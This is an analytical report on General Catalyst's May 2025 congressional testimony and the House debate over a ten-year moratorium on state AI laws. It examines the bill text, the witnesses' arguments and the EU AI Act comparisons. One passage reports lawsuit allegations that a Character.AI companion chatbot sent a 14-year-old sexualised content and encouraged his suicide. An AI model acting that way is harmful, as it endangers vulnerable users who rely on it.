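# General Catalyst's May 2025 testimony to Congress on AI regulation

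## The hearing and the proposed ban on state AI laws

On 21 May 2025 Marc Bhargava, a managing director of the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, testified to Congress on how the United States should regulate artificial intelligence. He was one of four witnesses at a hearing titled "AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership", held by the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, chaired the subcommittee. A week earlier the full committee had approved a proposal to bar states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. Much of the hearing was about this proposed moratorium.

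Republican staff had planned a broader discussion. Their memo of 19 May, which the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* describes, posed three questions. It asked how far a "patchwork" of state laws (the critics' word for AI rules that differ from state to state) was hurting American competitiveness, what the European Union's AI Act could teach as a cautionary tale, and what the country would risk if China pulled ahead. The witnesses were:

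- Sean Heather, senior vice president for international regulatory affairs and antitrust at the US Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby.
- Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organisation critical of the large technology companies.
- Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.
- Marc Bhargava, who spoke for General Catalyst and the startups it funds.

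Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led a bipartisan House task force on AI the year before, remarked that the hearing had turned into a debate about the moratorium and summarized the witnesses' positions on it. In the official transcript, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), he describes Kak as "very opposed", Thierer as "strongly supportive" and Bhargava as "supportive but with some caveats". When Obernolte asked Heather, he said the Chamber would support the moratorium. The description of Bhargava was Obernolte's own. In his spoken testimony, Bhargava asked for a single federal framework and never mentioned the moratorium.

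### Preemption and the budget bill

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress usually writes a national rule and decides in the same act how much room to leave the states. The moratorium came with no national rule, so the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* that it was not preemption in the traditional sense. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, made a similar complaint in a statement a colleague read for him. He pointed out that Obernolte's own task force had recommended that Congress study preemption first, and use precise definitions if it went ahead.

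Republicans had also taken the unusual step of putting the moratorium into a budget reconciliation bill, the large tax and spending package that President Trump wanted by early July. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats, so the moratorium could become law without any Democratic votes. However, the Byrd Rule allows any senator to object that a provision in a reconciliation bill is extraneous to the budget. The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), which opposes the moratorium, explains the rule. The presiding officer rules on the objection, with advice from the Senate Parliamentarian, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

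A ban on enforcing state law does not look much like a budget item, but the same section of the bill gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025) anticipated that Republicans might link the two. Obernolte did so at the hearing, saying it would be "nonsensical" to spend the money while an array of state laws interfered with the effort. Another Republican, John Joyce, reading a statement for the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, argued that if state rules held developers back, the tools might never be built or might cost the government more.

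The ban was still only loosely connected to the money. The Department of Commerce could use the funds only internally, to replace old business systems, adopt AI models to raise efficiency, and improve cybersecurity. A state's rules on election deepfakes seem unlikely to interfere with any of these uses, and the ban would have applied even if the department never spent any of the money.

### What the text barred

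The committee had advanced the moratorium by 29 votes to 24, according to *Proposed federal moratorium on US state level AI regulation passes House committee*, a report by the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. The moratorium's operative sentence is in section 43201 of the reconciliation bill, H.R. 1. The version before Congress on the day of the hearing barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years from enactment (U.S. Congress, 2025). The ban applied to enforcement, so a legislature could still have passed an AI law, though it would have had little reason to.

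The definitions are broad. An AI model is a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs. An AI system is any software, hardware, application or tool that runs "in whole or in part" on AI. The broadest term, automated decision system, covers any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues "a simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, to replace or materially influence a human decision. A decades-old statistical formula for credit scores would probably qualify, since the definition doesn't require a chatbot or a neural network.

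The bill then listed what states could go on enforcing, in four clauses:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or to ease its deployment;
- laws whose primary purpose and effect is to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures in a way that helps AI adoption;
- laws that place no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability, for instance), unless the requirement comes from federal law, or comes from a generally applicable law that treats comparable non-AI systems in the same manner;
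- laws that impose no fee or bond, unless it is reasonable, reflects costs and treats AI like comparable technology.

A generally applicable law, such as one against fraud, covers conduct whether or not AI is involved. Obernolte told critics to "read the freaking bill" and said states could keep enforcing any law that did not specifically target AI, including their consumer-protection laws.

That was surely the intention, but the drafting is worse than Obernolte acknowledged. The four clauses are joined by "and", so on a literal reading a law would have to satisfy all of them to survive, and no ordinary fraud statute has the primary purpose of helping AI spread. A court could still reach Obernolte's result by holding that a fraud statute is not a law "regulating" AI and so needs no exception. Kak made a related point about California's privacy law, telling The Markup that one could reasonably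 read the exceptions to protect it, but "we can't count on the fact that courts will see it this way".

Even people who had studied the bill misread the rule of construction, the heading over the exceptions. Thierer told the subcommittee that it made removing legal impediments to AI the moratorium's primary purpose. The Center for American Progress, which argued the opposite case, quoted the same phrase and read it the same way. In the bill, the phrase describes the state laws that would remain in force.

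### Two laws and one chatbot

Two state laws might apply to a company that uses a chatbot to answer its customers. One is a disclosure law like Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, which requires certain businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI. All other businesses must say so if a consumer asks. The other is a law against deceptive trade practices, the kind that attorneys general have long used against misleading advertising.

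The ban would block Utah's disclosure law. The act regulates the chatbot, which is an AI system, and no exception applies. The duty to disclose is a requirement on AI systems that no federal law imposes. Nor is the act generally applicable, since a business that staffs its chat window with people doesn't have to give the notice. Senator Maria Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) lists the Utah act among the laws that states could no longer enforce.

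If the company tells customers that a licensed nurse is answering their questions when the chatbot is, then on Obernolte's reading the state could still sue under the deceptive-practices law. That law forbids the lie whether the replies come from a chatbot or an untrained clerk.

Keeping the deceptive-practices law would not fully make up for losing the disclosure law. An official can enforce a disclosure duty by showing only that the notice was missing, but winning a deception case requires showing that the company misled people, and a chatbot's failure to say what it is may or may not mislead them. Kak based her objection at the hearing on this gap. She argued that without specific rules, consumers would depend on slow and costly litigation after the harm had happened.

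Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, gives many other examples of laws at risk, including Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and three cities, Maryland's rules for the AI its agencies buy, and provisions in 17 states' privacy laws that let consumers opt out of automated profiling. Cantwell opposes the ban, and she acknowledges doubt about some of her examples, such as the laws that protect performers from AI copies.

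The House changed the text before passing the whole bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, the day after the hearing. The passed version, reproduced in the legislative archive AGORA as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI that had "entered into interstate commerce", but exempted any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. In the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, a committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer-protection groups and would safeguard enforcement against child sexual abuse material.

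The criminal exception mattered, but it covered only parts of some laws. A state could have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexually explicit deepfake, but Cantwell points out that the victim could have lost the right to sue under state law. Even with the exception, Cantwell still counted Utah's disclosure rule as blocked. The "and" also stayed in the text, but no court had to interpret it because the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill that July.

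### The quarrel over sequence

Republicans at the hearing argued that the issue was urgent because state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January. Joyce said the bills differed in their definitions, requirements and enforcement, and that small firms would struggle most with 50 sets of rules.

The number counts proposals, most of which never become law. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* counted 99 AI-related state laws passed in 2024 and 61 in 2025 by mid-May. The Center for American Progress judged many of those minor or friendly to the industry, and could find only five enacted laws that governed private-sector AI across industries. A startup in May 2025 therefore faced far fewer than 1,000 new regimes, but it was uncertain which bills would pass, and that uncertainty can also affect investment decisions.

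Democrats objected mainly that states would have to stop enforcing their protections immediately, before a federal law existed to replace them. "First pass essential national protections, and then deal with preemption," said Kim Schrier of Washington. Few of them defended the patchwork of state laws itself. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed that it was bad for businesses and consumers. Obernolte said nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years and that he would love to see it last only months.

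The two sides were closer on the goal of a federal law than the tone of the hearing suggests, but they disagreed about what would get Congress to pass one. Obernolte thought a ban would get everyone to negotiate, and that without one the states would grow attached to their own frameworks and resist a national law, as he said they had over data privacy. Trahan thought a ban would give Congress one more reason to wait. She said Republican leaders had killed the failed privacy bill under pressure from the technology companies, and Bilirakis replied that Democratic leaders had blocked an earlier one. Given that history, it is hard to be confident that Congress would have passed a federal law quickly, with or without a ban.

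### General Catalyst and its witness

General Catalyst is a venture capital firm, which raises money from large investors and buys stakes in young companies. It began in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about 25 years before the hearing, and Bhargava said it had backed more than 800 startups, including Airbnb, the payments company Stripe and the defence company Anduril. It raised about $8 billion in October 2024, according to Tech.eu's *How General Catalyst plans to allocate its largest ever $8B global fund* (2024). Benzinga's *General Catalyst eyes $10B funding effort* put its assets under management at more than $40 billion by 2025, up from about $18 billion in 2021.

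General Catalyst's AI holdings range from small companies to developers of leading models. Bhargava named Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Mistral, a French developer he called Europe's leading AI company; and Hippocratic AI, which makes software to assist nurses. The firm invested in Mistral again in September 2026, as part of a €3 billion funding round that valued the company at €21 billion, according to *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z on Mistral AI’s €3 Billion Series* (2026), a notice from Latham & Watkins, the law firm that advised General Catalyst.

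Bhargava presented himself as a voice for founders who cannot afford "buildings full of lawyers". Much of General Catalyst's portfolio fits that description, but Anthropic and Mistral do not. General Catalyst therefore had money at stake in AI rules for model developers as well as in rules for the small firms that build on their models.

The firm set up a policy arm, the General Catalyst Institute, in 2024. Maryam Mujica is its president, and General Catalyst describes it as a bridge between venture capital and government. Its services to portfolio companies include advocacy, help with regulatory risk and what it calls "market access and shaping". The institute has written to the White House about the administration's AI Action Plan and analysed the technical standards under the EU's AI Act. It lists Bhargava's appearance among its statements on AI.

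Bhargava invests in early-stage startups and co-leads what the firm calls its creation strategy, which starts new companies and transforms existing ones. He previously founded a company that helped institutions invest in digital assets. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase later acquired that company.

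## What General Catalyst told the subcommittee

Bhargava (2025), in *Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava*, argued for one national set of AI rules. The testimony is a few pages long, and he read most of it aloud at the hearing. He warned that rigid or premature rules could push AI companies abroad and weaken national and economic security, and that having no guardrails could harm people and erode public trust. To avoid both, he wanted rules that protect safety and fundamental rights while leaving room for investment. He concluded that a national framework was "preferable to a patchwork of state policies".

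That conclusion doesn't follow from the two dangers alone. They are reasons for moderate rules, and a national law can be as rigid as a state one. Bhargava also needed to show that differences between states are harmful in themselves. He gave two reasons in his written statement. He called regulatory certainty the most important variable, and he said Congress had replaced confusing state laws with a national framework in the early days of the internet. He gave a third reason, the cost to small companies, only under questioning.

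He ended with four recommendations:

- Investors should demand transparency, less bias and ethical standards before a company reaches product-market fit, the point at which it has a product that enough customers want.
- Companies should adopt model cards, algorithmic audits and red-teaming early, as an "industry best practice". A model card is a short standard document stating an AI model's purpose, limits, training data and test results. An algorithmic audit is a structured check of an AI system's data, behaviour or effects, often by an outsider. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.
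- Industry, academia and civil society should create standards together and stress-test AI systems, because government cannot govern AI alone.
- Government should support pilot programmes, public research and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a firm tests a product under relaxed or adapted rules.

None of these would create a legal duty. The first is a job for investors, the second is a job for companies, and only the fourth is clearly a request for government spending. This is odd because the statement's main request is for certainty from Washington, and a voluntary best practice gives companies little certainty and state legislatures little reason to hold back from regulating.

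The timing in the first recommendation makes sense. A young company depends on its investors and has few customers to upset, so it can easily change its training data or drop a risky feature. But those investors also want the company to grow fast, and Bhargava did not say what should happen when growth conflicts with reducing risk.

### From best practice to legal requirement

Bhargava gave the most detail in response to Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, who asked about requiring developers to use standard documents such as model cards. He liked the idea, which he credited to Google, and named four areas that a federal framework could cover: how companies gather data, how they train their models, how they test the outputs, and what harm their technology might later cause. He suggested that AI models from third parties could test one another to save money, though people would have to stay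 involved.

Lee then asked whether such disclosures should be voluntary, required only for high-risk uses, or mandatory across the industry. Bhargava said they could be required as long as the requirement was "minimalistic". His answer went well beyond his written statement. It is also more persuasive than his complaints about regulation, because he was accepting a requirement that would apply to companies his firm had invested in.

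He did not say whether the duty would cover all AI or only high-risk uses, or whether the disclosures would go to a regulator, to customers or to the public. His list also does not seem minimal, since a startup would have to document its data and training, arrange both automated and human testing, and write an account of possible harms.

Bhargava also set conditions. The rules had to be federal, companies had to help write them, and the government needed staff who could evaluate companies' submissions. He complained that companies in the firm's European portfolio had submitted material for audits of three models and waited more than a year without a real reply. The staffing condition may have been the hardest to meet in 2025. In his opening statement, Pallone accused the Trump administration of firing key technical experts and cutting consumer protection agencies' resources.

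Earlier in the hearing, Trahan had asked Bhargava what meaningful transparency requirements would look like. Bhargava talked about Europe's fragmented markets and slow audits but never described a requirement. He came closer to describing one when Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican, asked how Congress could write AI policy that would last. Bhargava said models change every three to six months, so Congress should set out processes and avoid technical details. He said a transparency guideline could cover what data a company uses and how it trains and tests its model, and a red team could then try to make the finished system do something bad.

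This is a sensible answer to the problem Kean raised. A duty to test and report can still apply after several generations of models, while a rule that names a particular benchmark or model size can go out of date within a year. But because Bhargava proposed no pass mark and no power to keep a failing product off the market, a company could run the tests, find serious faults, report them and still be in compliance.

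Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, asked Kak how to make transparency more than a "box-checking exercise". Kak wanted disclosure along the whole supply chain, including from the large developers that do not reveal their training data. She also said some practices should simply be illegal.

Kak and Bhargava agreed more about disclosure than the rest of the hearing would suggest. Both wanted developers to explain where their data came from and companies to think through the effects of their products. Kak defended Colorado's AI act as a set of baseline disclosures and impact assessments, which resemble the first and last items on the list Bhargava gave Lee. They disagreed about which level of government should impose such duties, and Bhargava did not join Kak in asking for bans.

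### Bhargava's position on the moratorium

Obernolte's phrase, "supportive but with some caveats", does not distinguish between three positions that a witness could hold separately. The first is that a national framework would be better than 50 state ones. The second is that the framework, once Congress has passed it, should preempt state AI laws. The third is that states should stop enforcing those laws even before a framework exists, as the moratorium required.

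Bhargava clearly held the first view. He seems to have held the second too, though he never used the word "preemption". He told Lee that the framework should come from the federal government, "not the State governments", and told Joyce that the country needed a federal solution instead of state rules. He took no position on the third in his written statement or at the hearing.

Bhargava had little chance to respond to Obernolte. In the transcript published by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Obernolte gives his summary and turns directly to Heather. He returned to Bhargava only to agree with the written passage on regulatory certainty, and ran out of time without asking him a question. Bhargava then answered six more members without correcting anything. His silence is weak evidence that he agreed, because a witness has little reason to correct a friendly questioner.

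Bhargava's answer to Russ Fulcher, an Idaho Republican, is slight evidence against Obernolte's reading. Bhargava said states were regulating AI partly because the federal government "has not stepped up", and he urged the two parties to turn the House task force's report into law. This suggests he saw a federal law as the solution to the patchwork of state rules, and the moratorium did not include one. But he also told Joyce that states lack the capacity to keep up with AI, and someone who believes that might well accept a pause in state regulation. He is most fairly described as supporting a federal framework in place of state rules without taking a position on the moratorium.

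Others in the industry had been much more explicit. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) covers what companies requested that March, when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. TechNet, a technology lobby, wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models (the most advanced ones) until national standards existed. Google and IBM asked for preemption. Hendrix (2025), in *Transcript*, made a table of quotations from the hearing that quotes each of the other three witnesses on the moratorium, but for Bhargava uses the sentence about preferring a national framework.

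The General Catalyst Institute submitted its own letter about the plan to a public consultation. NITRD, the federal research programme that helped run the consultation, posted 10,068 responses. General Catalyst describes the letter as recommendations important to founders and startups, without mentioning state laws. Bhargava also answered written questions after the hearing, but the government's online record lists those answers without printing them.

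### The firm's own experience as evidence

Bhargava drew much of his evidence from his own work, beginning with how General Catalyst decides whether to invest. He told Bilirakis that the firm does four things with every AI company it backs, wherever the company is based. It examines the company's training data, including how the company collects and filters it. It also looks at the company's training systems, stress-tests the models' outputs, and asks the founder to write down what harm the product could eventually cause.

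He later proposed these same four areas to Lee and told her they were the same. The federal framework he had in mind was essentially General Catalyst's pre-investment review made into a public rule. The firm has about 200 employees, by his account, and runs these checks on every AI investment, which is some evidence that the investor, at least, can afford them, though he did not say what they cost the startups.

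It is much less clear whether the checks work. Bhargava named two companies that had passed, Mistral and Anthropic, and none that had failed. An outsider cannot tell whether the review is demanding or a formality without knowing how often the firm has declined to invest in a company or made it change something. He also did not say who carries out the stress tests or whether the firm repeats them. If models change every three to six months, a check made before an investment will soon be out of date.

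An investor's review also has a different purpose from a regulator's. General Catalyst has good reason to look for problems that could ruin a company, such as training data it had no right to use, but less reason to worry about harm to people who are not customers and are unlikely to sue. For example, when a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects a tenant, the customer is the landlord, and the tenant may never learn that the software played a part.

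The second piece of evidence was Bhargava's experience with a digital-asset company he had founded. When Kean asked how a patchwork of state rules affects a startup in practice, Bhargava said his company had struggled to compete with a larger one because it lacked the lawyers and compliance staff to deal with each state separately. He acknowledged that his point was about innovation in general, not AI specifically.

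There is no particular reason to doubt Bhargava's first-hand account, which shows how differing state rules can hurt a small company, but it doesn't show how much the AI laws of 2025 were hurting anyone. Digital-asset companies often need a licence from each state before they can serve customers there. The state AI laws discussed at the hearing mostly required disclosures or assessments, or banned particular uses, and such rules are usually less of an obstacle to entering a market. Bhargava also gave no figures for his legal costs or lost business.

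The third case was Hippocratic AI, whose representatives were in the room. When Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, asked for examples of successful sandboxes, Bhargava instead proposed one in which the government, healthcare companies and their investors could watch products like Hippocratic AI's in a supervised trial, then use what they learned to write rules for AI in healthcare. He said, without giving a source for either figure, that hospitals with overworked nurses have 7 percent more deaths and that nurses spend at least 42 percent of their time on routine tasks rather than treating patients.

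Even if both figures are right, they describe the shortage of nursing time and don't show whether the software is safe or saves any of that time. A sandbox could help to find out, which is a good reason to run one. It would need a comparison with ordinary care, a way to record mistakes, and someone with no stake in the product to judge the results. In Bhargava's version, the investors watch alongside the government, and he did not explain how the government would keep its judgement independent of theirs.

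### Who bears the burden

Bhargava's main argument against state-by-state rules was that large technology companies can cope with them but startups cannot. This reasoning is sound, because working out what a law requires costs roughly the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand. The smaller company therefore spends a much larger share of its income on this work, and must spend it again in each state with a different rule.

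Nobody at the hearing could say how much contradictory state laws might cost. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, asked Heather for data. Heather had an estimate for one part of the EU's AI Act, but said it was too early for good figures on Colorado's law because states were not necessarily enforcing such laws yet.

Kak, who spoke before Bhargava, gave a different account of what holds small AI companies back. She said that building ever larger AI models takes enormous resources, which a handful of large technology companies own. Those companies can "play kingmaker" for smaller firms downstream because they control both the inputs those firms need and the routes to customers. In her view, even the newer model developers depend on the large companies to survive.

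Bhargava told Fulcher nearly the opposite, that the United States leads in AI because of its startups and not because of Big Tech. He cited OpenAI and Anthropic, which support his point because both started small and grew very fast. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for money and computing power as it grew, and Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google, so both also fit Kak's description.

The two accounts are compatible, since a startup can face high legal costs and a powerful supplier at once, but they lead to different remedies. Suspending state laws would reduce the legal costs but not the supplier's power, and it could leave a startup worse off if one of those laws had helped it. Kak told Mullin that large developers try to pass responsibility for harm to the smaller firms that use their models, and that those firms often lack the information to work out what went wrong. Startups would probably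 welcome a state law that made large developers hand over that information, even though they would have another law to read. Kak also pointed out that many of AI's customers are small businesses, which need protection from sellers who exaggerate what their products can do.

A law's effect on startups depends on what it requires and who must comply. Bhargava did not name a state AI law that had harmed a company in the firm's portfolio, and no member asked him to. One documented example, including the cost of compliance, would have supported his case better than the general argument did.

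### What the firm stood to gain

General Catalyst had several financial interests in how AI was regulated. In *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement*, submitted to a Senate forum in December 2023, Carlson (2023), who later became the first president of the firm's policy institute, called the firm one of the largest investors in emerging AI in the United States, Europe and India. Bhargava told Joyce that the firm had backed more than 100 healthcare companies over roughly a decade. Its interest in model developers has also become more valuable. Sourcery's *General Catalyst's First-Ever Quarterly Review*, a 2026 interview with the firm's chief executive, Hemant Taneja, refers to a funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion.

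The firm also has an interest in businesses that use AI. In his written statement, Bhargava listed "AI enabled roll ups" among his responsibilities, a phrase he left out when he spoke. In a roll-up, an investor buys several small companies in the same trade and combines them, in this case using AI to take over some of the work. General Catalyst's profile of him lists bookkeeping, accounting, auditing and insurance as areas of interest. A state law on automated decisions in insurance, for example, could affect his own investments as well as those of the founders he spoke for.

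This is a reason to ask for outside evidence where Bhargava's policy advice matches the firm's interests, though it doesn't make his claims false, and he was open about whom he represented. The overlap is closest on sandboxes. Three months after the hearing, General Catalyst's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) told founders that the White House's support for sandboxes was a "unique opportunity" for healthcare companies, and cited Hippocratic AI as the kind of company that would thrive. It also described a General Catalyst subsidiary, the Health Assurance Transformation Company, as already working as a "health innovation sandbox" through its investment in the Ohio hospital system Summa Health and its partnerships with more than 20 other systems. That sandbox brings together hospitals, insurers and the firm's portfolio companies. The description doesn't mention a regulator, whose supervision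 distinguishes a regulatory sandbox from an ordinary product trial.

The same article advised healthcare founders to evaluate each state's regulatory environment when deciding where to launch first. That advice is in some tension with the case against a patchwork of state rules. Differences between states raise a company's costs once it operates in many of them, but they also let a young company start where the rules suit it. A single national framework would remove that choice.

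## The evidence on harms, Europe, China and the early internet

Bhargava argued mainly from his firm's experience, while the other three witnesses used broader evidence. Kak described people whom AI had injured. Heather and Thierer pointed to European regulation and competition with China, and Thierer also cited the laws Congress passed for the early internet. Bhargava also discussed Europe, China and the early internet, and some of his claims about them are easy to check.

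### Reported harms

Kak's most serious case was that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida. He died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot made by Character.AI, whose products imitate companions and fictional characters. Kak told the subcommittee that the chatbot had lured him to his death. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said it had sent him sexualised content and encouraged him to "come home". These were a lawsuit's allegations, according to an Associated Press article in the hearing record, and no court had yet decided whether the chatbot caused his death, though both women spoke as if the facts were settled.

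Kak also described a grandmother in Texas who took a call from what sounded exactly like her grandson, asking for bail money. A suspicious bank teller stopped the payment. Similar stories are easy to find. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, describes a woman in Arizona who heard what she thought was her daughter sobbing, and a demand for thousands of dollars in ransom. It is hard to say how common such calls are. Winters (2026), a consumer advocate, told a Senate committee that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI went on sale. But losses had been high for years before that, and the timing alone doesn't show how much of the increase came from cloned voices rather than other scams.

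Kak's other two cases involved far more people. She said an AI system in Arkansas had cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people, and another in Michigan had falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud. Both systems made decisions about public benefits, and neither was a chatbot. They illustrate how one faulty system can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone with authority notices. But they are awkward evidence for trusting the states, because state agencies were using the software. The moratorium might still have made such failures harder to prevent, since it threatened state rules on how agencies buy and use AI.

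Kak also responded to the Republicans' figure of 1,000 state bills, saying that about half of the proposed state legislation concerned deepfakes, which are AI-generated or manipulated images, video or audio of things that never happened. PYMNTS's *State-Level AI Legislation Balloons Amid Rise of Deepfakes* gives nearly the same share, but it is undated and may describe an earlier year's bills. Ballotpedia's *State Deepfake Laws Hit Record Pace* (2025) counted 64 new deepfake laws by the end of July 2025, while MultiState counted 61 AI laws of every kind by mid-May. The dates and methods differ too much to calculate a percentage, but deepfake laws were clearly a large part of what states were passing.

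If Kak was roughly right, the count of bills greatly overstates the problem for a company like Hippocratic AI, which a law against fake pornography would barely affect. In AI Now Institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful Handout to the AI Industry*, Kak adds that the broadest laws already passed, in California and Colorado, mostly require companies to disclose when they use AI. But even if Kak was right about the bills, around 500 would remain on other subjects. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for State AI Regulation* (2025) lists bills on AI models, training data, copyright and the labelling of AI-made content, many of which a small developer would have to read.

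### Whether existing law was enough

Thierer replied that the law already covers harms like these. *Adam Thierer Testimony* (Thierer, 2025) lists laws against unfair and deceptive practices, civil rights laws, product recall powers, liability for defective products, and ordinary lawsuits for damages. He cited a 2023 statement in which the heads of four federal enforcement agencies said their existing powers applied to automated systems, and a similar notice from the Massachusetts attorney general. Obernolte made the same argument when defending the moratorium's exception for generally applicable laws. Heather argued that governments should regulate products, services and outcomes, regardless of the technology behind them.

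Some of Kak's own examples support them. She praised the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, for acting against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system kept misidentifying people, and against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings too long. The commission did not need an AI law for either case, and the people suing over Setzer's death did not need one either. Voice-clone scams are fraud, which is a crime everywhere, and the main difficulty is catching the scammers.

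Heather's example was less helpful to his side. Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, had cited a Washington Post investigation that found New Orleans police had secretly used facial recognition in ways that broke a 2022 city ordinance. Heather said this sounded like a failure of enforcement, since a rule already existed. But that rule was a local restriction on an AI technology, which the moratorium would probably have stopped the city from enforcing.

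The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed two days before the hearing, is also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law was enough. It requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, within two days of a victim's request. Joyce, reading Guthrie's statement, praised it as a narrow law that filled a gap in existing law. Kak pointed out that states had acted on deepfakes well before Congress did. Republicans therefore accepted that general laws could miss an AI harm, but disagreed with Kak about how often this happened and whether states should be the ones to respond.

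Kak's objection to relying on lawsuits was strongest for permanent harms such as Setzer's death, which damages cannot undo. She wanted rules that apply before harm occurs, including firm bans on the most dangerous designs, regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine, and limits on what companies do with the private thoughts people share.

The threat of a lawsuit can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to make its product safer. Kak thought this clearly wasn't working, since companies were releasing many more products like the one Setzer had used. That is only partial evidence, because a growing market for AI companions doesn't prove that each new one is dangerous. But deterrence depends on victims recognising what happened and being able to sue. Someone whose home care is cut by an unexplained formula may be unable to do either, and even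 a successful case can't restore the months of lost care. On the evidence at the hearing, existing law looks reasonably adequate for fraud but much weaker where an injury is permanent or hard for the victim to detect.

### Europe's AI Act as a warning

Thierer warned that American companies were caught between the "Brussels effect" of European regulation and the "Sacramento effect" of state laws like California's. He quoted Democratic governors who shared his worry. Ned Lamont of Connecticut feared a "patchwork quilt", Gavin Newsom of California had vetoed a major AI bill, and Jared Polis of Colorado had endorsed a federal moratorium after signing his own state's AI law. This is good evidence that the concern crossed party lines, but Newsom's veto shows that a state can stop a bill it considers excessive without Congress.

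Heather (2025) made the fullest case against the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and puts heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he argued that the EU never properly checked whether its existing consumer and product laws were sufficient, and then labelled far too many uses high-risk. He also objected to fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide sales and to a draft code of practice for general-purpose models, which he said would force companies to disclose trade secrets.

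Like Bhargava, Heather said small companies would suffer most. Yet he also criticised the draft code for going easier on them, arguing that safety should depend on a product's risk, not its maker's size. He thought some exemptions were reasonable but suspected that others were meant to help European companies against American ones. His criticism is relevant to the American debate because lighter duties for small firms are an obvious way to protect startups without suspending state laws altogether.

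When Guthrie asked for an example of European rules going too far, Bhargava cited a clause he thought was Article 10. He said it required a dataset to be relevant, representative, "free of errors" and complete, and that in more than a decade in technology he had probably never seen an error-free dataset. His description matches the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, but legislators softened the clause before the EU enacted the law in 2024. Article 10, which applies only to high-risk systems, now requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for its intended purpose.

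Bhargava was therefore criticising a requirement that the EU had already dropped. He could fairly have complained that the new wording is vague, since a startup still has to guess how much data cleaning will satisfy a regulator. But this was his only specific example of an excessive European rule, and it shows lawmakers listening to the objection he was making.

The hearing's main cost figure came from Guthrie and Heather, who both said a company would pay €330,000 to comply with just one part of the act. Neither named the study behind it. The number appears to come from 2021 research for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. That study estimated that a company without a quality management system, meaning the internal procedures used to keep a product up to standard, would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up. The €330,000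 figure was thus the top of a range forecast three years before the act became law, and it applied only to companies with high-risk products.

### What explains Europe's lag

Heather noted that American organisations produced 40 leading AI models in 2024, against 15 from China and three from Europe. The AI Act can't explain much of that difference, because it came into force only in August 2024 and its main deadlines were still to come at the time of the hearing. However, companies can start spending, or decide to go elsewhere, before a law applies to them. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the Chamber two weeks after the hearing, said the act was already penalising developers and small businesses, and backed a Polish proposal to delay it.

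Bhargava's complaint about year-long waits for audit replies has the same timing problem, because a wait that began by early 2024 started before the AI Act was in force. He didn't name the companies, the auditors or the law involved, and the delays may have been due to a badly staffed European office.

The EU's older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a better test because companies have had to follow it since 2018. Heather told Fulcher that such differing rules shut small and medium-sized firms out of foreign markets, and that Europe was going to revisit the GDPR because it had gone too far. An EU decision to revise its own law is stronger evidence against it than an American lobby's objections.

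Trahan argued that it was wrong to blame Europe's shortage of large technology firms on its rules, which she thought played only a small part. The United States, she said, had built its technology industry on decades of public research funding, immigration policies that attract founders, lenient bankruptcy laws and a tolerance for risk, and Europe had less of each. She called the choice between regulation and innovation a false one, as does the title of an article by the legal scholar Anu Bradford in the hearing record.

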